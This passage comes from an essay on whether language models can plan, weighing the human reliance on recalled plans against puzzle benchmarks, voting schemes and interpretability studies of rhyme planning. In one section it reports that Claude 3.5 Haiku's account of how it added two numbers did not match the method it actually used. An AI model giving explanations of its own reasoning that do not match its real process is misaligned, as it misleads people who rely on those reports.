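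Shojaee and colleagues object that letting models write programs defeats the purpose of the test. They compare the test to a mathematics exam, where the teacher knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can work it out by hand. Khan and colleagues reply that forbidding programs makes the model write out thousands of steps like a clerk. The two sides are partly talking about different abilities. People also know methods they can't carry out reliably, which is why they use pencil, paper and computers.

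In 2026, language models still did much worse on some tasks when they couldn't run code. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested leading models on circuits with many layers, and they got 88% right with code but only 1% without it. On the wider set of 44 tasks that Srivastava and colleagues used, GPT-5's accuracy fell by about 17% without tools.

Another way to improve reliability is to divide the puzzle into single moves and check each one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. For each move, the system collects separate answers from a language model and accepts the first one to lead every other by a set number of votes. It also discards answers that show warning signs of a mistake.

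Voting works so well because requiring a larger lead sharply reduces the chance that a wrong answer wins. Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time, the answers are independent, and the wrong ones all agree with each other, which is the worst case. If an answer must be k votes ahead to win, the odds against the wrong one winning are 99ᵏ to 1. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 34% with a required lead of three votes and about 99% with a lead of four.

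This result is good evidence that accumulated errors limit models on long tasks, and that checking can remove them. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the system's designers had already divided the task into moves, which no one did for the people in the human experiments.

Disk-by-disk scores for the newest models are harder to find. The six models Igbinedion and colleagues tested are all from 2025, so their scores are already out of date. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, and still predicts that accuracy will fall sharply once a solution is too long for a model to keep track of. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and compares three ways of using it: one long reply, repeated restarts from the last position, and single moves made with no record of earlier ones. The third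 way is enough in principle, because the current position of the disks always determines the best next move.

### What disguise does to people and to models

Disguising a puzzle makes it harder for both people and models, but researchers have measured the effect differently. They timed people on the monster puzzles and counted how many Blocksworld problems models still solved after the names were changed.

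This choice of measure affects the comparison. If people had been given only as long as the ordinary tower took, many would have failed the disguised one, and the disguise would seem to have ruined their planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro also needed more work to solve disguised puzzles, writing longer reasoning for them even though their structure had not changed.

The disguises also differ, since the monster puzzles make the player picture more, while Mystery Blocksworld changes only the words. Igbinedion and colleagues used a very mild disguise for the Tower of Hanoi, changing only the labels on the pegs, for example from 1, 2 and 3 to X, Y and Z. A proper comparison would give people and models the same written instructions for a disguised puzzle and record both successes and effort.

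### Thinking time and length of working

If reasoning models find the same problems hard as people, they should write longer reasoning on the problems that take people longer. People take longer to solve Tower of London problems as the number of moves rises from one to five, and reasoning models write more as the number of disks rises. Both also do more work on disguised puzzles.

The pattern changes on harder problems. In the study by Fimbel and colleagues, young adults stopped taking longer once puzzles needed more than five moves, and they still nearly always succeeded. But the models tested by Shojaee and colleagues wrote less on the largest towers and failed. Igbinedion and colleagues found that correct answers were about 54% longer when the model's output had included complaints about length, which suggests that the amount of working depends on more than the puzzle's difficulty.

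*Think Fast* (2026) includes 340 Tower of London problems of one to seven moves, which models have to solve in the fewest moves without writing out any working. It doesn't allow a direct comparison with people, because its human times, from 1.2 to 46.2 seconds, are estimates from a formula based on older experiments, not times from people who solved the same problems. For example, the formula adds 2.5 seconds for each move that seems to lead away from the goal and subtracts 0.3 seconds for each of up to three alternative shortest solutions. The estimates may be too high for the longer problems if people's times level off with practice.

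## If people plan from memory too, can language models be called planners?

People rely on memory and still plan, so relying on memory doesn't disqualify a language model as a planner. Whether a model does plan depends on what it can do when it has no suitable plan to recall, which varies with the model and the task. The critics' strongest remaining argument is that language models can't reliably check their own plans.

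### The parity argument

The evidence about people suggests an argument in four steps, which applies the same rule to people and machines.

1. People are planners.
2. People do much of their planning by recalling old plans, following routines and taking shortcuts.
3. A system can therefore rely heavily on recall and still be a planner.
4. So evidence that a language model relies on recall doesn't show that it can't plan.

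People rely on recall and still plan, so relying on recall doesn't rule out planning. This doesn't show that language models plan, because a notebook of solutions to a hundred mazes relies on memory even more than people do and doesn't plan at all.

| Claim | Effect of the comparison with people |
|---|---|
| Anything that relies on recall can't plan | Refutes it |
| Solving a familiar puzzle doesn't prove planning | None, and the claim is true of people too |
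| Language models only recall | None, because only tests of models can settle it |
| Language models plan | None |

A critic could reject the second step. On the strict definition that Kuperwajs and colleagues use, someone who repeats yesterday's route isn't planning. People would then be planners only because they sometimes compare options, and recall would be an alternative to planning. This objection works for pure routines such as changing gear, but less well when the same plan involves both recall and comparison. Players of the six-box game remembered short sequences of moves and then chose among them. The fire officer on the overpass recalled a harness, a strap and a belt, and imagined using each one.

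### Defenders of the comparison, and Kambhampati's answer

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, come close to making the parity argument. They suggest that language models may do a simple, heuristic kind of planning "just like humans", who have a limited general ability to plan but still plan ahead when they speak. As evidence of people's limits, they cite work on the planning fallacy, the tendency to misjudge how long tasks take. Evidence that people reuse plans and look only a few steps ahead would support the comparison better.

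Other defenders write about reasoning in general. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) compares how reasoning models work with people's fast, intuitive thinking, and calls it odd to test models on problems that most people couldn't reason through without mistakes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had taken strange mistakes by GPT models as proof that they lack a model of the world. In Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that people don't have a neat one either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well.

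Kambhampati briefly compares language models with people but does not discuss how much of people's own planning is recall. He says that language models have almost as much trouble as people in memorising text exactly. He distinguishes knowing about actions from assembling them into a working plan, and counts past cases and standard recipes only as knowledge. He considers a shortcut to be reasoning only if the person using it can establish from first principles that the answer is correct.

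This lets him reply to the parity argument by saying that people who recall a plan are still planning if they adapt and check it. But few people check their plans as strictly as he requires. The officer on the overpass tested the belt in his imagination and still missed that it was too big. If a check has to be a proof, the officer wasn't planning. If an imperfect check is enough, whether language models plan depends on how good their checks are, which experiments can measure.

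Kambhampati's group also argues, as Maar and colleagues report, that a system that takes the same time to produce every token can't be doing principled reasoning, because a hard problem should need more computation than an easy one. An ordinary language model does about the same amount of computation before each token. The comparison with people doesn't rebut this argument, since people can think for longer before they answer. A reasoning model can do something similar by writing out more steps on a hard problem, so the argument applies more strongly to models that answer immediately.

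### When there is no plan to recall

When nothing they remember fits, people can search, adapt an old plan or invent a new one, as the officers at the pumping station fire often did. In *We should not describe LRM's as "thinking"* (mathbabe blog, 2025), a mathematician describes giving the Tower of Hanoi to a 16-year-old son. The son took about a minute to understand the puzzle and two more to find the recursive solution, and then knew how to solve it for any number of disks.

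One teenager in a mathematician's family is weak evidence about people in general. Most of the university students in Welsh and Huizinga's experiment couldn't describe the whole strategy afterwards. The story also leaves out whether the son had seen the puzzle before, and whether he could have made the 255 moves for eight disks without a mistake.

People sometimes correct their own wrong guesses by criticising them, but Kambhampati sees no basis for assuming that language models can do the same. In two studies from his laboratory, models did worse when they checked their own answers, because they accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones.

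The parity argument can't answer this objection alone, because the objection identifies something people have and the notebook lacks. The best reply is that recent models also have something to use when memory fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of a set of new planning problems, even when the problems were disguised, and o4-mini corrected its own program after running it. The self-checking studies date from 2023, before reasoning models existed. People's ability to adapt is also limited, as the set effect shows. The strongest models may therefore differ from people only in degree.

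### Trial and backtracking in written working

Reasoning models often write text that looks like search. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts the sentences in this text by function. Some set out the next steps, often starting with "First" or "Let me". Others confirm a result or question an earlier step, as in "Wait, hold on, is that correct?"

In their 2025 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling this text "thinking", because the word implies that the text resembles the steps a person would take. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) accepts that the text helps models perform better, but argues that there is only circumstantial evidence that it corresponds to their internal computations. It speculates that the text may help by adding useful context to the question.

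In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a clear mismatch between the method a model described and the method it used. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. To trace what happens inside it, they built a substitute for some of its parts from about 30 million features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a number ending in 9.

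When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model's explanation described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to explain addition from its training text, and learned to add through a different process.

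A model's written reasoning may not describe what happens inside it, but it could still help the model solve a problem, as notes help a person. Suppose a model writes a move, then writes that the move is illegal and tries another. The correction affects everything it writes afterwards, so the model has searched through moves in its text, whatever happened inside it.

A model that writes "Wait" may or may not be checking its work. Discussing the study by Shojaee and colleagues, mathbabe notes that reasoning models sometimes reach the right answer to an easy puzzle, keep working and finish with a wrong one. A planner with a reliable check would have kept the right answer. Researchers could test whether a written check affects the final answer by removing or reversing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

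### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for planning before the model starts writing. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected the model to write most of the line without preparing for the end and to choose a rhyme at the last moment.

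They then changed these features in the model itself to see what would happen.

- Suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line as well as its last word, to fit "habit" instead.
- Suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" changed the ending only when they did it at the line break.
- Adding "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems made the line end with that word in 70% of cases.

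The chosen ending therefore influenced the words before it, much as a goal determines the steps towards it in means-ends analysis. But the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they studied. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their method misses some plans. They also say that the method gives them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are its successes.

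*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines this kind of planning more strictly. A model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes the word to appear and also shapes the words leading up to it. Predicting a model's later words isn't enough to show planning, because anyone can predict the next words of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

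Researchers tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" only if "accountant" will follow. The largest model usually chose "an", while the two smallest always chose "a". Turning off the model's internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. In rhyming couplets, changing the rhyme at the end of the first line often changed the last word of the second line, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

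Maar and colleagues also found planning in 23 openly available models. They compared a model's internal activity after lines with different rhymes, and used the difference to steer the model from one rhyme towards another. With one Google model, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then took second lines that models had written, removed the final word, and had the same models complete them without the first line. The models chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line had led towards it.

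| Study | Models | Where researchers made the change | Last word | Words before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Changed in 70% of 25 poems | Adapted |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Last word of the first line, or line break | Changed in most models | Adapted |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 5 models, 0.6 to 14 billion | End of the first line | Matched the new rhyme about 40% of the time in larger models | Little sign of adapting |
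| Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?* | 4 models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Line break | Unchanged | Only the first word changed |

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Maar and colleagues asked whether a line led to its own rhyme more often than to others, while Hanna and Ameisen asked whether the new wording led to the new rhyme better than the old wording did. The results also depend on where the change is made. In Jacopin's final test, replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model at the last word of the first line, but only in some at the line break.

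A change at that last word may make the model respond as if the first line had ended with a different sound. That would change the rhyme without any planning, so the evidence about the words in between matters more.

The effect seems to grow with model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found signs of the coming rhyme at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested. The study looked for information about the rhyme but didn't show that the models used it, and Hanna and Ameisen consider that kind of evidence insufficient.

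Fitting half a line to a rhyme is planning on a very small scale. The model has one goal a few words away, whereas a Blocksworld plan has steps that can undo one another. The poems are good evidence that language models sometimes prepare for what comes later, but weak evidence that they can make a long plan. The rhyme itself probably comes from memory, as it would for a person who knew that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it".

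### Do people and models retrieve in the same sense?

In the parity argument, "memory" may mean two different things. The boy who remembered buying a donut recalled a particular day and knew it was in the past. A language model has no such record of its training. What it learned is spread across its weights, the numbers that determine its output. If recall in people and retrieval in models have nothing important in common, we can learn little about one from the other.

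But people rarely plan from particular memories either. The fire officers mostly relied on their knowledge of general types of fire, and Botvinick and Plaut's network learned its coffee routine without storing a list of steps. Both kinds of memory resemble a language model's weights more than the boy's memory of his trip to the supermarket does.

The three senses of retrieval in language models also have counterparts in how people solve the Tower of Hanoi, so each sense should be compared with its human counterpart.

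A model can also use memory and reasoning for the same answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features that led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut that skipped Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". In Logan's theory of skill, people similarly retrieve old answers while working out the new one.

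One remaining difference is that people can change a plan after a single failure and remember the change for years. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it learns from a failure only while that failure is in its input text. Developers can give it notes or train it further, but the fact that people also plan from memory gives no reason to think that a model learns from experience as they do.

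### Similar mistakes with different causes

People and language models both struggle with long Tower of Hanoi problems, but perhaps for different reasons. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, argues that people often fail because they run out of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for models with gigabytes of it.

A model has to keep track of a changing position by using the text it has already written, which is different from having gigabytes of storage. Still, Marcus has a point, because the model can refer back to every earlier move, while a person working in their head can't. He also quotes Iman Mirzadeh, who led the Apple study with Shojaee. Mirzadeh says the team was arguing that the models' process wasn't logical, since giving them the algorithm didn't help, and not that people have no limits.

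The parity argument doesn't depend on people and models making similar mistakes for the same reasons, because the human comparison is only meant to show that relying on memory is compatible with planning. Shared causes matter for the stronger claim that models must think as people do because they make similar mistakes. The addition example counts against that claim, since a model can use a different method from a person even when both get the right answer.

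People and language models don't always make similar mistakes either. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) examined arguments in which a conclusion about two groups must follow from two statements. Google's PaLM 2 models reasoned correctly on some arguments where people reason very poorly.

### Are people the right standard?

Marcus grants that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, and calls this a weakness in the Apple paper's argument. He replies that people invented computers and calculators to do large, tedious problems reliably, so a machine should do better. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he adds that cars have more stamina than people and calculators don't make arithmetical errors. He accuses defenders of a "bait and switch" for promising a technology that will change the world and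 then asking for credit when it makes the same mistakes as people.

This is a good objection to excusing an unreliable product by pointing to human error, but it doesn't show that the product can't plan. A forgetful person still plans, though unreliably. Someone deciding whether to let a model schedule a hospital's operating rooms needs to know how often its schedules fail. Human error is relevant to that decision only if people would otherwise do the scheduling.

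The right standard for judging language models depends on the purpose. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* suggests that accuracy matters more than resemblance to people for most uses, except research that uses models to study human thinking. But deciding whether models are planners at all does require comparing them with people, because people are the clearest example of planners.

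### What is left of the critics' argument

One version of the case against calling language models planners holds up whether or not they use memory. In their 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models can neither plan nor verify plans by themselves, but can suggest ideas. They propose that a model write a candidate plan and a separate program check it against the rules. If the plan fails, the program reports the problem and the model tries again. The fact that people plan from memory too doesn't weaken this proposal, since people also benefit when somebody else checks their plans.

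Their claim that models can't plan by themselves is now too broad, because recent reasoning models solve many new problems without help. The claim about checking holds up better, and Kambhampati has made a milder version of it about reasoning models. He told Marcus that these models don't reliably learn any single algorithm and only approximate one over longer and longer problems, but that this doesn't make them useless.

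A separate program isn't always needed to check a language model's answers, since voting among repeated answers solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. But that system checked one move at a time. Checking a whole plan is harder, and so is recognising that no plan will work, which o1-preview usually failed to do in 2024. The case for a separate checker depends on how often current models still miss that a problem has no solution.
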